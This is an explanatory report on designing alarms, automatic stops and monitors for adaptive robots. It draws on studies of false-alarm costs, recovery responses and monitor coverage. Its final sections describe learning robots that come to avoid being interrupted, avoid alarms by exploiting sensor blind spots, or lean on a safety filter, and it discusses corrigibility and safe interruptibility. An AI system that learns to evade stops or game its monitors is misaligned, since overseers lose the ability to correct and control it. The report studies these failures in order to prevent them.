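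Students with the perfect alarm took an average of 0.41 seconds to respond. Those whose alarm often sounded falsely took 1.69 seconds to respond to real failures, longer than the 0.91 seconds of students with no alarm. They still responded to 93% of the real alarms, so the delay probably came from checking the gauge first. They also did worse at the joystick task than the students with the perfect alarm, even while their alarm was silent, which suggests that they kept checking the gauge between alarms. Missed failures did less harm than false alarms, because students whose alarm missed most failures responded in 0.37 seconds when it did sound.

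At 1.5 metres per second, the fetching robot would travel almost two metres further in the extra 1.3 seconds before anyone intervened. More than half of the alarms in the experiment were real, compared with 1 in 21 in the calculation above.

Experienced professionals may cope better with false alarms. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar records around 497 alerts from actual operations, 47% of them false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and ignored no more of them. They often acted before the alert sounded. A likely explanation is that controllers already follow the aircraft on radar and use the alert as a backup to their own judgement. Someone assembling parts at a workbench isn't following the fetching robot in this way, so the students' results are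 a better guide to how that person would respond.

The best threshold depends partly on how often people respond to alarms. In the earlier example of the fetching robot's grip alarm, the 10-newton limit caught nine hazards, three more than the 15-newton limit, but raised 60 false alarms, so only about 1 alarm in 8 was real. The lower limit's advantage depends on the alarm stopping the robot automatically. If the alarm only lights a lamp, people who ignored a third of the alarms would act on only six of the nine hazards, as many as if they responded to every alarm at the higher limit.

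### Robots that ask for help

A robot can raise fewer alarms by asking for help only when a person is likely to make a difference. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026), 20 people supervised a real Spot robot as it explored an outdoor area. They also had to check the robot's labels for objects it had detected. When the robot got stuck, they could place a point on a map for it to walk to.

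Each person completed three ten-minute sessions in random order. One session had no alerts. In another, a fixed rule raised an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. In the third, a program trained on 134 simulated missions decided when to raise an alert. It took account of how much progress the robot would make alone and how much a person's help would add.

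| Average result | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to help and then to progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score (lower is easier) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned alerts did best on every row. The effect sizes were moderate (Kendall's *W*, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.47 for the area and 0.53 for workload), and the sample was small and mostly novices. Because the alerts concerned lost progress, the study supports using them to keep a robot working but does not test whether they would protect people.

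Even the learned program sent a request for help every 56 seconds on average, and the robot took 11 seconds to recover after each one. An operator who had to attend throughout each recovery would spend almost 80% of their time on four such robots. With six, requests would arrive faster than one person could handle them and would build up, as Waymo's confirmation requests did.

A robot that waits longer before asking for help can also avoid needless interventions. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people watched a simulated robot explore tunnels and chose when to step in. Novices intervened significantly earlier than people with more experience, who gave the robot more time to recover by itself. A novice watching a damaged robot try new gaits might interrupt it before it found one that worked. A message such as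 "trying another way to walk, no help needed yet" could prevent this, as long as the robot was in no danger of falling on anyone.

People rate a robot more highly when it admits a mistake, but it is unclear whether this makes them safer. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people solved puzzles with a robot that froze, misplaced pieces or failed to grip them. They rated trust and intelligence higher when the robot acknowledged a failure, even if it said only that something might have gone wrong. In Jiang and colleagues' outdoor study, trust did not differ significantly between the three conditions, although performance did. Designers should measure whether people respond correctly, since higher trust could mean that they check the robot less often.

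Requests for help fail when the problem develops too quickly. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) tested alarms that predicted when drivers would take control from their cars' automation. The alarms preceded 33% of 308 takeovers, by a median of one second, with false alarms in 2.3% of ordinary driving windows. Only 20% of all takeovers had at least one second of warning. A looser threshold flagged 57% of takeovers but raised false alarms in 10% of ordinary windows.

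*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends telling the person at a handover what the robot is doing, what hazard it has detected, what it can no longer do, which actions are available and how much time remains. Nobody can absorb all of that in a second, so the survey leaves fast physical hazards to automatic protection.

### When people bypass the safeguard

An automatic stop does not depend on anyone noticing an alarm, but people can switch it off or work around it, and they have more reason to do so if it often interrupts them. *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, from Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV), reports a survey of 839 people, most of them safety professionals, conducted between 2020 and 2022. On average, they estimated that people bypass safeguards on 27% of machines, and do so permanently on 10%. A permanent bypass also endangers anyone who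 does not know about it.

A 2006 study found that people bypassed about 37% of protective devices on metalworking machines, according to KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012). The new survey's lower figure of 27% does not show that the problem has shrunk, because it counts machines rather than devices and covers all sectors. The survey's estimate for wood and metal companies alone is almost 40%.

People bypass safeguards mainly to get a particular job done. In the survey, 63% of respondents named troubleshooting as one of the tasks for which people bypass safeguards most often, and 52% named setting up or adjusting the machine. Often the worker needs to see the machine move, and the manufacturer has provided no safe way to do so. About 45% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently bypass movable guards such as interlocked doors, compared with 15% for devices such as light barriers.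 DGUV attributes the difference to these devices getting in the way less.

DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021) cites expert estimates that bypassed safeguards account for over a quarter of work accidents on machines, and EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) puts the number of resulting injuries at about 10,000 a year. Managers often know about the bypassing. In companies where managers tolerated it, 37% of respondents reported an accident caused by bypassing, twice the share in companies where managers did not. Companies that tolerate bypassing may be careless in other ways too, so tolerance probably does not explain the whole difference.

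The survey gives only indirect evidence that needless stops lead to bypassing, because it did not ask about false alarms or adaptive robots. But an adaptive robot will probably need a lot of troubleshooting, because its behaviour keeps changing and people will want to watch it move to find out why. A slow inspection mode with its own protection would let them do this without disabling the normal stop. The workshop should also record every bypass. If workers switched off the fetching robot's 10-newton stop for a third of its trips, the stop would catch about six of the ten hazards, the same number as a 15-newton stop that was always on.

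### When a warning can replace a stop

Warnings make the most sense when a person has information that the monitor lacks. A technician who gets an alert about a 12-newton grip can look through the camera, see worn pads and a metal part, and let the delivery continue. But a warning doesn't stop the robot by itself, so it gives no protection if the technician is at lunch, handling another robot's alert, or ignoring alerts after too many false alarms.

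A designer can decide between the two by working out what would happen if nobody responded:

| Situation on the fetching robot | If nobody responds | Role of the warning |
|---|---|---|
| The pads are wearing out but still hold the part | The robot may drop a later part, so it must refuse new jobs once the pads reach a set limit | Replaces the stop until then |
| The robot does not know which workbench ordered the part | It waits in a parking bay and the delivery is late | Replaces the stop |
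| Someone is standing in the aisle ahead | The robot would hit them | Comes before an automatic slowdown or stop |
| The fingers may have closed on a hand | The injury gets worse | Comes after an immediate response, to bring help |

A warning before a stop has to start early enough for the person to move. At 1 metre per second, the fetching robot must keep about two metres from a person. If someone needs 2.5 seconds to notice the signal, understand it and step aside, the robot travels 2.5 metres in that time, so it should signal from about 4.5 metres away. The robot need not slow down if the person moves, but otherwise it still brakes at the usual distance.

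A humanoid that needs a second to reach a balanced stand can warn people to keep back during that time, but it must begin the stop without waiting for them to move.

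## Working out which response an alarm should trigger

A grip alarm on the fetching robot could trigger a warning, a retry or a stop, and the designer has to choose one before the alarm sounds. To compare them, the designer needs to know how the same run would end after each response. An ordinary run shows the result of only one response, but in a simulator the designer can return the robot to the same moment, as in the study of the humanoid's stops, and try each response in turn.

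### Several responses from the same moment

*RESCUE* applies this method to two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, which control a simulated arm that moves objects on a table:

1. The arm attempts its task, with a limit of 220 steps. Every eight or ten steps, the program saves the complete state of the simulator and the policy.
2. The program returns to a saved state and restarts the run several times, with small random changes to the arm's movements. In some restarts the policy simply continues. In others the arm first follows a fixed recovery script: it freezes, releases anything it was gripping, pulls back and lets the policy try again.
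3. The program counts how many restarts finish the task in the time that was left.
4. A state counts as recoverable if the estimated chance of success is at least 50%. The last recoverable state in a run is its recoverability horizon.

The estimate is deliberately cautious. A state counts as recoverable only if at least ten of 16 restarts from it succeed. The whole study used 128,340 restarts and 1,562 runs, 262 of which failed.

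In the main test, OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 of 481 altered versions of its tasks. Fourteen of those failures had a moment when the robot could have recovered by continuing with the policy. The number was 33 with the recovery script and 34 when either response could be chosen. Whether a robot can still recover therefore depends on the available response as well as its state.

The script did not help everywhere. The table includes two versions of OpenVLA-OFT that the researchers weakened by adding random errors to its movements:

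| Policy | Failed runs | Recoverable by continuing | Recoverable with the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5 | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, moderate errors | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, large errors | 87 | 51 | 41 |

A likely reason is that the weakened policies often failed by chance, so another try could succeed. The script takes 20 or 30 steps and may let go of an object the arm was holding well. The unweakened OpenVLA-OFT benefited more from a change of position. When the researchers removed the random changes, continuing rescued none of the 61 failures they could replay exactly, while the script still made 31 of them recoverable.

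The chance to recover often passes early. When the policy continued running, the median horizon, after which that chance was gone, was step 44 of 220. In runs where the arm tried to grasp the object and later dropped it, the horizon came seven steps after the first grasp attempt and 34 steps before the drop, so an alarm triggered by the drop would come too late. Every monitor in the study raised most of its alarms after the horizon, but an alarm at a random time would also come too late in about 73% of recoverable OpenVLA-OFT failures.

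Researchers can also find the last useful moment on a physical robot, with more effort. In *PREFAIL*, Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026) studied an arm that carries a box at full speed on a flat tray, held only by friction. They repeated the same movement, pressing the emergency stop at different times, until they found the latest stop that kept the box on the tray. In one demonstration, the box would have fallen 0.86 seconds into a 1.2-second movement. By slowing down as the estimated risk rose, the robot kept the box on the tray and finished in 1.3 seconds. Moving slowly from the start would have taken at least 1.8 seconds.

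### When mostly correct alarms cost more than they save

A monitor that rescues some runs will also interrupt others that would have succeeded. The calculation in *RESCUE* covers one response, stop-and-reset, in which the robot abandons the attempt, someone restores the scene and the robot starts again. It measures every penalty in resets. The median successful run takes 97 steps and counts as a penalty of 0.1 resets, so the penalty per step is *c* = 0.1/97, or about 0.00103.

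A correct alarm saves only time, because a failing run would need a reset anyway. If a failing run lasts *T* steps and the alarm comes at step *t*, the saving is

*S* = *c* × (*T* − *t*)

A false alarm costs a reset and all the work needed to complete the task afresh, minus the time that the interrupted run would still have taken. If *C* is the average cost of completing a task without a monitor, and *r* is the number of steps that were left, the loss is

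*L* = 1 + *C* − *c* × *r*

Let *p* be the share of runs that fail, *d* the share of failures that the monitor catches and *f* the share of successful runs that it interrupts. The monitor breaks even when *p* × *d* × *S* equals (1 − *p*) × *f* × *L*, so the highest affordable false-alarm rate is

*f*\* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *d* × *S*/*L*

One monitor in the study raises an alarm when the arm's hand has barely moved for some time. On OpenVLA-OFT it caught 87.9% of failures, on average at step 133 of 220, so *S* is 87 steps, or 0.090 resets. *C* was 0.297. The false alarms interrupted runs that had 54 steps left on average, which makes *L* 1.241. With 13.7% of runs failing, *p*/(1 − *p*) is 0.159, and

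*f*\* = 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.090/1.241 = 1.01%

The researchers had set the threshold to give false alarms in 5% of successful runs. On new runs the rate was 7.25%, about seven times the maximum acceptable rate for the monitor.

In 1,000 attempts, this monitor would correctly stop about 121 failing runs, saving 11 resets' worth of time. It would also stop 63 runs that were going to succeed, wasting 78 resets' worth. Two-thirds of its alarms would be right, yet the average time per completed task would rise by 28%. Even a monitor that recognised every failure at the first step would need a false-alarm rate of no more than 3.3% to avoid adding time overall.

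These figures assume that the penalty for one reset equals the value of ten successful runs. That penalty seems high for a robot that can clear its own workspace and low for one that has to wait for a technician. The monitor still did worse when the researchers made a successful run worth half a reset, although by a smaller margin.

### Monitors compared with never intervening

The study tested four kinds of monitor and did not show that any of them had a lower cost than never intervening on the unweakened policies. The monitors had come out ahead on the usual measures of detection and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons. The researchers then chose thresholds to minimise cost, and five of the eight resulting set-ups never raised an alarm in the final test. Some of the differences were too small to settle, so the results do not prove that monitoring is useless on these policies.

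Some results differed with the weakened policies. In three of six tests, a detector based on SAFE, which learns from past failures, led to fewer resets per completed task than never intervening. The largest reduction was 0.043 resets per completed task, with a policy that failed 34% of the time. At that failure rate *p*/(1 − *p*) is 0.52, more than three times its value in the main test, so the same monitor could raise over three times as many false alarms before it did worse than never intervening, if nothing else changed. But a high failure rate does not guarantee that a monitor will reduce resets. On the weakest policy, which failed 58% of the time, the monitor that watches for lack of movement added 0.26 resets per completed task.

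When alarms triggered the recovery script, a milder response than a reset, the extra loss fell to between a third and a thirteenth of what it had been. The formula's figures suggest why. At step 133, the rest of the run adds a loss of at most 0.09 resets, while finishing the task saves about 1.3. Continuing in some way therefore has a lower expected loss than resetting if its chance of success is more than about 7%, provided nobody is in danger.

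Other studies found responses that did better than leaving the policy alone. Landeg and Tambe (2026), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, had a simulated arm retrace its recent movement after an alarm and then try again. On long tasks, success rose from 61.0% to 68.4% for one VLA, from 85.3% to 92.4% for another and from 94.7% to 96.3% for π0.5. They counted completed tasks without penalizing slow runs and gave every run twice the usual time limit, so these gains are compatible with the losses in *RESCUE*.

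Landeg and Tambe also give a simple test for any response: it raises the success rate if it rescues more failing runs than it spoils successful ones. On one set of short tasks, π0.5 succeeded 124 times for every failure, so a response that spoiled 1% of the successes would lower the success rate even if it rescued every failure. Retreat length also matters. On the long tasks, with a low alarm threshold, long retreats lowered π0.5's success rate by 1.9 percentage points, while short retreats raised it by 0.8.

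Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CheckVLA*, kept the alarm fixed and varied only the response. Their simulated robot plans movements in batches and can rewrite the remaining ones after an alarm. From identical starting points, the best rewriting rule changed 16.9% of outcomes from failure to success and 2.8% from success to failure. Waiting for the next scheduled plan changed 7.4% to success and 4.8% to failure. Making a new plan without regard to the movement in progress changed 10.1% to success and 8.9% to failure.

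### Adding the cost of an injury

The break-even formula in *RESCUE* accounts for time and resets but not injury. All 262 failures in the study were runs that reached the time limit, so stopping them early could only save time. If the fetching robot has closed its fingers on someone's hand, limiting the injury matters far more than saving time.

Although *RESCUE* does not do so, the formula can include injury. Let *H* be the average harm, measured in resets, that a timely alarm averts in a failing run. *H* adds to the saving from each failure that the monitor catches. It also makes a false alarm more expensive, because the robot has to make a fresh attempt, which may itself end in harm. On average there are *p*/(1 − *p*) failures for every completed task, so

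*f*\* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *d* × (*S* + *H*) / (*L* + *H* × *p*/(1 − *p*))

With the OpenVLA-OFT figures, the affordable false-alarm rate rises quickly:

| Average harm per failure, in resets | All alarms in time to avert it | Half of the alarms in time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 11% | 6% |
| 10 | 50% | 25% |

The observed false-alarm rate of 7.25% would be acceptable if the average harm were one reset and every alarm came in time, but not if half the alarms came too late. However large the harm, the acceptable rate stays below 87.9%, the share of failures that the monitor catches. Above that, the monitor would interrupt a larger share of good runs than of bad ones.

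Stopping may also do harm, for example if a humanoid falls or another driver hits a stationary car. Suppose each failure does as much harm, on average, as one reset, and each stop adds half that much. The acceptable rate then drops from 11% to about 4%, even if every alarm comes in time. *Optimal Abort Policy for Mission-Critical Systems under Imperfect Condition Monitoring* (2025) points out that aircraft and other vehicles that can abandon a mission may still fail on the way back, so turning round may be unnecessary if finishing would be quicker.

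To estimate *H*, designers need tests that count dangerous events as well as completed tasks. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran such tests in *SafeLoop*, with 384 simulated runs for each response. Their system saves arm positions that its risk predictor rates as safe. When it predicts a hazard, the system moves the arm back to a saved position before the policy tries again. Arm hazards are collisions, jams and uncontrolled movement, while object hazards are dropping, toppling or disturbing something.

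| Response | Tasks completed | Runs with an arm hazard | Runs with an object hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 20.8% | 30.2% |
| New movement from the same position | 60.4% | 16.6% | 13.5% |
| SAFE detector, then stop | 56.3% | 4.7% | 10.7% |
| SAFE detector, then backtrack | 58.0% | 4.4% | 9.9% |
| SafeLoop, return to a saved position | 59.6% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

Returning to a saved position removed most of the hazards without reducing the number of completed tasks. Choosing a new movement on the spot left far more arm hazards, probably because an arm wedged against something needs to back out first. The results in the two rows with the SAFE detector are too similar to show that backtracking is better than stopping.

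Lou and colleagues found a similar result in tests on physical robot arms, with about 78% fewer hazards and roughly the same success rate across three tasks of 25 runs each. But a dropped cup is much less serious than a crushed hand, so the designer still has to decide how much each kind of hazard matters.

### A stop that cost few completed tasks

A protective stop can greatly improve safety with little loss if the robot had almost no chance of finishing its task. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested such a stop on a simulated arm controlled by π0.5. A barrier certificate is a function *B* that gives each state of the robot a danger score. The score is never negative, is at least 1 everywhere outside the safe region and does not rise on average from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, a robot that starts with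 a score of 0.05 has at most a 5% chance of ever leaving the safe region.

In the arm test, neural networks learned the danger scores from fault-free runs, so the scores may be wrong once the robot's behaviour changes. The monitor looks for evidence that they are rising when they should not. It begins with a value of 1 and at each step multiplies it by

1 + *λ* × (change in *B*)

where the monitor chooses the weight *λ* from earlier steps only. If *B* rises by a fifth at every step and *λ* is 1/*B*, the evidence grows by 20% a step. With an alarm at 10, at most 10% of runs can have a false alarm while the certificate is valid. Cao and colleagues wanted earlier alarms, so they started the threshold at about 3.7 and let it rise to 10. In this example the alarm would come after about eight steps instead of 13, but the guaranteed limit on false alarms loosens to about 27%.

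The arm opened a drawer, put a bowl on a plate and put a bottle on a rack. Leaving a box-shaped workspace counted as unsafe. The researchers introduced six faults and ran each one 30 times. The faults turned the arm's commands in the wrong direction or pushed its hand with a constant force. After an alarm, the arm stopped and its brakes locked.

| Fault | Unsafe runs, without and with the stop | Completed tasks, without and with the stop |
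|---|---|---|
| Commands turned by 90° | 12, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Commands turned by 137° | 15, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Commands turned by 180° | 24, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Turned by 90°, small commands ignored | 12, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Push of 10 newtons | 0, 0 | 12, 10 |
| Push of 25 newtons | 20, 7 | 0, 0 |
| All 180 runs | 83, 19 | 12, 10 |

The stop cut unsafe runs from 46.11% to 10.56%, while completed tasks fell only from 6.67% to 5.56%. Little function was lost because five of the six faults had already left the arm unable to complete any task. The arm could work through only the 10-newton push. None of those runs had been unsafe without the stop, so stopping made them no safer and prevented two of the 12 successes. An adaptive robot that copes with a fault is in the same position, so the favourable overall results are weak evidence of how stopping would affect it.

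The monitor raised no alarm in 30 runs without a fault. That is encouraging, but showing that the false-alarm rate is below 1%, the acceptable rate for OpenVLA-OFT, would take about 300 fault-free runs in a row without an alarm, as with the humanoid's stops.

Most of the 19 remaining unsafe runs were too fast for the monitor. In some of them, the arm left the workspace within 39 steps, or about two seconds, before enough evidence had built up. A simple limit on the hand's position, set far enough inside the workspace to allow for braking, might catch these cases because it doesn't need evidence to build up first.

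Repairing the cause helped the task much more than stopping did. For each task and fault, Cao and colleagues used three extra runs to measure how the arm's commands turned into movement, then corrected the policy's commands to compensate. With this correction, the policy completed 56.11% of the faulty runs, and the arm left the workspace in only 0.56%.

Early stops can hinder such a repair because they cut off the data it needs. On the bowl task with the two largest rotations, alarms came after 23 to 38 steps, and the updated policy then succeeded in only one of 20 runs. With a threshold that allowed longer runs, it succeeded in 16. But across all the faults, that threshold left 22.22% of runs unsafe despite the stop, about twice as many as the threshold that stopped runs earlier.

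### What a designer has to estimate

To compare responses for a particular alarm, a designer needs these quantities:

| Quantity | Where the estimate can come from |
|---|---|
| Share of runs that fail | Logs from the robot's own job, because a harder test would exaggerate the monitor's value |
| Share of failures the monitor catches, and when | New runs that played no part in setting the threshold |
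| Share of successful runs it interrupts | The same new runs, not the rate that the threshold was meant to give |
| Chance of finishing after each response | Restarts from saved simulator states, with some checks on the physical robot |
| Time each response takes, including any reset | Timed trials with the people who will do the work |
| Harm if the robot carries on, and how much of it comes after the alarm | The risk assessment, accident records and tests that count hazards |
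| Harm that the response itself can cause | Trials of the stop or recovery in the postures and places where alarms occur |

Designers can mostly estimate the first five by testing. Harm is harder to estimate because serious injuries are rare and people disagree about how to weigh them against lost work. A designer who cannot settle on a figure can work out how large the harm would have to be to justify the stop. For the OpenVLA-OFT monitor, with its 7.25% false-alarm rate, the average harm from a failure would have to be equivalent to about 0.6 resets, if every alarm comes in time and the stop itself is harmless. Suppose a reset takes five minutes and one failure in 1,000 would injure someone. Stopping is then worthwhile if preventing an injury is worth more than about 600 resets, or 50 hours of work.

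## What happens to the monitor when the robot goes on learning

A designer chooses the monitor's response using estimates from tests of one version of the robot. If the robot then learns, an unchanged monitor may prevent a smaller share of accidents, because the robot now runs into different kinds of problems. The robot may also learn from the monitor's stops, and what it learns depends on how its training program records them.

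### A safer driver in a less safe car

The accident rate of a monitored robot is a simple product:

accidents per kilometre = *h* × (1 − coverage)

Here *h* is the rate at which the robot would cause accidents without the monitor, and coverage is the fraction of those accidents that the monitor prevents. If coverage never changed, engineers could measure it once and test only the robot after each update. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) calls a similar arrangement promising. In it, one component keeps learning, for example to recognise pedestrians who have started wearing masks, while a safety supervisor checks for violations and switches the vehicle to a fail-safe mode.

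In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) call the assumption of constant coverage illusory. They tested it in a driving simulator, where a neural network drove the car, and saved copies of the network at five stages of its training. The monitor, a conventional program that stayed the same throughout, used laser measurements to estimate the distance and relative speed of objects ahead, and braked hard when the car came too close. Each copy of the network drove the same 2,400 scenarios, which covered 150 routes at four levels of traffic, with four random variations of each combination.

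Each run ended when the car crashed or reached its destination. The researchers then replayed the run with the monitor, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. Otherwise an early false alarm could have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard. With the lightest traffic, the results were:

| Training stage | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
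|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 69% | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 72% | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |

Without the monitor, the stage 5 driver crashed 42% less often than the stage 2 driver, but with the monitor it crashed 4% more often. A difference that small could be chance, but with the monitor, stage 5 crashed more often than stage 2 at all four traffic levels. The increase was largest with twice as many vehicles on the road, where stage 5 had 18% more crashes than stage 2 with the monitor and 26% fewer without it. Averaged over the four levels, crashes with the monitor rose from 0.154 per kilometre at stage 2 to 0.174 at stage 5. An engineer who reused the coverage from stage 2 would have predicted 0.107 for stage 5, which is 39% too low.

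Coverage changes because a monitor handles some hazards better than others, and training alters the mix. Suppose the fetching robot meets 100 hazards in 10,000 trips. In 80 of them it heads for something in plain view, and the monitor prevents 90% of the accidents. In the other 20, somebody steps out from behind a shelf, and it prevents only 20%. The table shows two ways in which learning could change these numbers:

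| Version of the robot | Hazards in plain view | Hazards from behind shelves | Coverage | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 80 | 20 | 76% | 24 |
| Steers around what it sees | 20 | 20 | 55% | 18 |
| Also drives closer to the shelves | 20 | 30 | 48% | 26 |

Coverage falls in both cases, but only the robot that drives closer to the shelves has more accidents than before. If the monitor handles each kind of hazard as well as before, removing hazards cannot increase accidents. Accidents increase only if the robot also creates more hazards of a kind that the monitor handles badly. The simulated car presumably did so by stage 5, since more crashes per kilometre got past the monitor than at stage 2.

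Terrosi and colleagues present the experiment as proof that a car can become less safe as its driver becomes safer, not as an estimate of how often this happens. Their car was very unsafe, and even at stage 5 it crashed about every 3.4 kilometres without the monitor. When the results are averaged over the traffic levels, the later stage has a safer driver but a less safe car in only one of the ten possible pairs of stages. Training from stage 1 to stage 5 cut crashes with the monitor by about a third.

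The experiment also left out accidents that the monitor might cause. In the heavier traffic, the monitor raised false alarms in about 0.8% of the simulator's time steps at stage 5, or roughly five steps in every minute of driving. On a real road, some of those alarms could have led to a rear-end collision. A driver that learns bold but safe manoeuvres could trigger more false alarms.

The researchers called for later tests with better-trained drivers, but such tests are hard to find. One possible remedy is to let the monitor learn as well. *EvoEye* (2026) describes a monitor that uses signals from inside the driving software to predict a collision in the next few seconds. It searches for informative scenarios, runs them in simulation and uses the results to refine its predictions. This could restore lost coverage, but engineers would have to retest the monitor and the driving software together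 whenever either changed.

### Learning to avoid the stop

Stopping a robot can also change what it learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that learns from rewards. It earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important job of carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut down the robot if it is outside and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing. If each job counts equally, outdoor work earns an average of 0.5, less than sorting, so the robot learns to stay inside.

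Deleting the interrupted runs from the training data does not reliably fix the problem, because it is likely to introduce another bias. For instance, if people stopped the fetching robot mainly on busy afternoons, the remaining data would come mostly from quiet mornings.

Orseau and Armstrong instead treat a stop as temporarily overriding the robot's own choices. When a stop order arrives, the robot follows a separate interruption policy with probability *θ* and otherwise follows its own. They define the robot as safely interruptible if its own policy still ends up as good as the best policy for a robot that nobody will interrupt again.

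Whether a robot meets this condition depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that keep an estimate of how much reward each action will bring in each situation. After every step, both move the estimate for the last action towards

*r* + *γ* × *N*

where *r* is the reward just received, *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and *N* is the estimated value of the next action. In Q-learning, *N* is the value of the best action available. In Sarsa, it is the value of the action the robot takes next, even if a stop forced that action on it.

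Suppose the fetching robot can deliver through a short aisle for a reward of 10 or a long one for a reward of 6. At the entrance to the short aisle, a supervisor turns it back on half of its trips, which earns nothing. With *γ* close enough to 1 to ignore:

- Q-learning values the short aisle at 10, because driving on is the best action at the entrance. The robot keeps trying the short aisle.
- Sarsa values it at 5, the average of 10 and 0. The robot switches to the long aisle, where the supervisor never stops it.

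The Q-learning robot earns an average of 5 per trip instead of 6, but it has not learned to avoid the supervisor. Sarsa needs only a small change to behave the same way. During a stop, it should update its estimate with an action its own policy would have chosen instead of the forced one.

The proof for Q-learning assumes conditions that few real robots meet. The number of situations must be finite, the robot must be able to get from any situation to any other, and it must keep trying every action in every situation forever. A robot that can permanently break its arm violates the second condition. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether every learning method can be made safely interruptible, and mention methods that search directly for a good policy as a doubtful case.

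The robot has to keep trying every action, but if it obeyed every stop, it would never find out what lies beyond the place where people stop it. So *θ* has to start below 1 and approach it gradually. One schedule in the paper sets *θ* to 1 − *c*/ln *t* after *t* steps, where *c* is at most 1. With *c* at 1, the robot would still ignore about 7% of stop orders after a million steps. A smaller *c* makes it more obedient but leaves it fewer chances to learn. A protective stop cannot work this way, so this kind of exploration belongs in a simulator.

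The result also depends on the robot's records. If a monitor cuts the robot's power in the short aisle and the log shows only that "drive on" received no reward, Q-learning will lower the estimated value of driving on, and the robot will learn to avoid the aisle too. To prevent this, the log has to show that the monitor had taken over.

*New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), from MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, welcomed the work as a new approach to corrigibility, the problem of building AI systems that do not resist correction. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) criticised news reports about a "big red button", since a kill switch is easy to install and the hard part is training a system that doesn't learn to avoid it. That paper extends safe interruptibility to several agents that learn together.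 In a fleet, robots queuing behind a stopped one could also learn to stay out of its aisle.

Safe interruptibility is the right goal for only some stops. The definition assumes that the rewards already describe the job correctly and that interruptions are unrelated to it. A shutdown because of rain fits these assumptions. But if the monitor stops the fetching robot because it was driving at someone, the robot ought to learn from the stop, or it will keep driving at people and depend on the monitor every time. The training program therefore needs the reason for each stop, so that the policy changes in response to hazards the robot caused but not to false alarms or the end of a shift.

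### Interventions as training data

An intervention is useful training data because it comes from a situation the robot handled badly. If a person takes over, their movements also show what the robot should have done. The robots in *Learning while Deploying*, described earlier, learned partly from such corrections. An automatic monitor usually provides only a warning or a crude response such as braking, so the robot may learn little from copying it. In Phan and colleagues' pendulum test, penalising unsafe commands worked better than copying.

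A robot that learns only from alarms cannot learn from the hazards the monitor misses. In the example with 100 hazards, the monitor prevented 76 accidents and missed 24. Suppose training taught the robot to avoid all 76 of those situations and changed nothing else. It would still have the other 24 accidents, and the monitor's coverage would be zero because it would miss every remaining hazard. The robot would lose less time to stops, which improves availability but not safety. Terrosi and colleagues ask whether training on a monitor's alerts would reduce coverage further, and in this extreme case it does. To make the robot safer, engineers also need data on the hazards the monitor missed, for example from reports by people in the workshop or from a second, independent sensor.

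The robot can also come to rely on the monitor. Suppose the policy commands 0.8 metres per second towards a person, and a safety filter reduces this to 0.2. If the log pairs the original command with the harmless outcome, training on it will teach the policy to treat 0.8 metres per second as safe there. The policy may then issue dangerous commands more often, and one could injure someone if the filter misjudges a distance. Recording both commands, and penalising the policy according to the size of the correction, would prevent it from learning this.

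Penalizing the robot for alarms can also teach it to avoid the alarm instead of the danger. If a laser scanner cannot detect people behind a certain shelf, the robot will receive fewer penalties for driving past that shelf than for using an open aisle where the scanner detects everyone. It would then trigger fewer alarms and appear to have improved.

Running the updated policy in a simulator with the monitor switched off helps reveal both problems. In the earlier test by Huang and colleagues, the retrained arm still collided in some runs when its filter was off. Few alarms are therefore a poor reason to remove a monitor, particularly if the robot is still learning.

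### What to check after an update

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers have to assess the learning component and its monitor together at every change. For the fetching robot, that would involve these checks:

| What to check | How an update can affect it | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Normal scores shift, so a threshold from conformal calibration on old runs may no longer limit false alarms | Recalibrate on new successful deliveries, with both new and worn pads |
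| Coverage | The robot creates a different mix of hazards | Run the new policy in a simulator with the monitor off and on |
| Stopping distance | Faster movements take longer to stop | Measure stops at the highest speed and load that the new policy uses |
| Fallback | The robot reaches states from which the fallback controller cannot recover | Start the fallback controller from states that the new policy reached |
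| Reliance | The policy leaves more of the work to the monitor | Compare the number and size of corrections per 1,000 trips |

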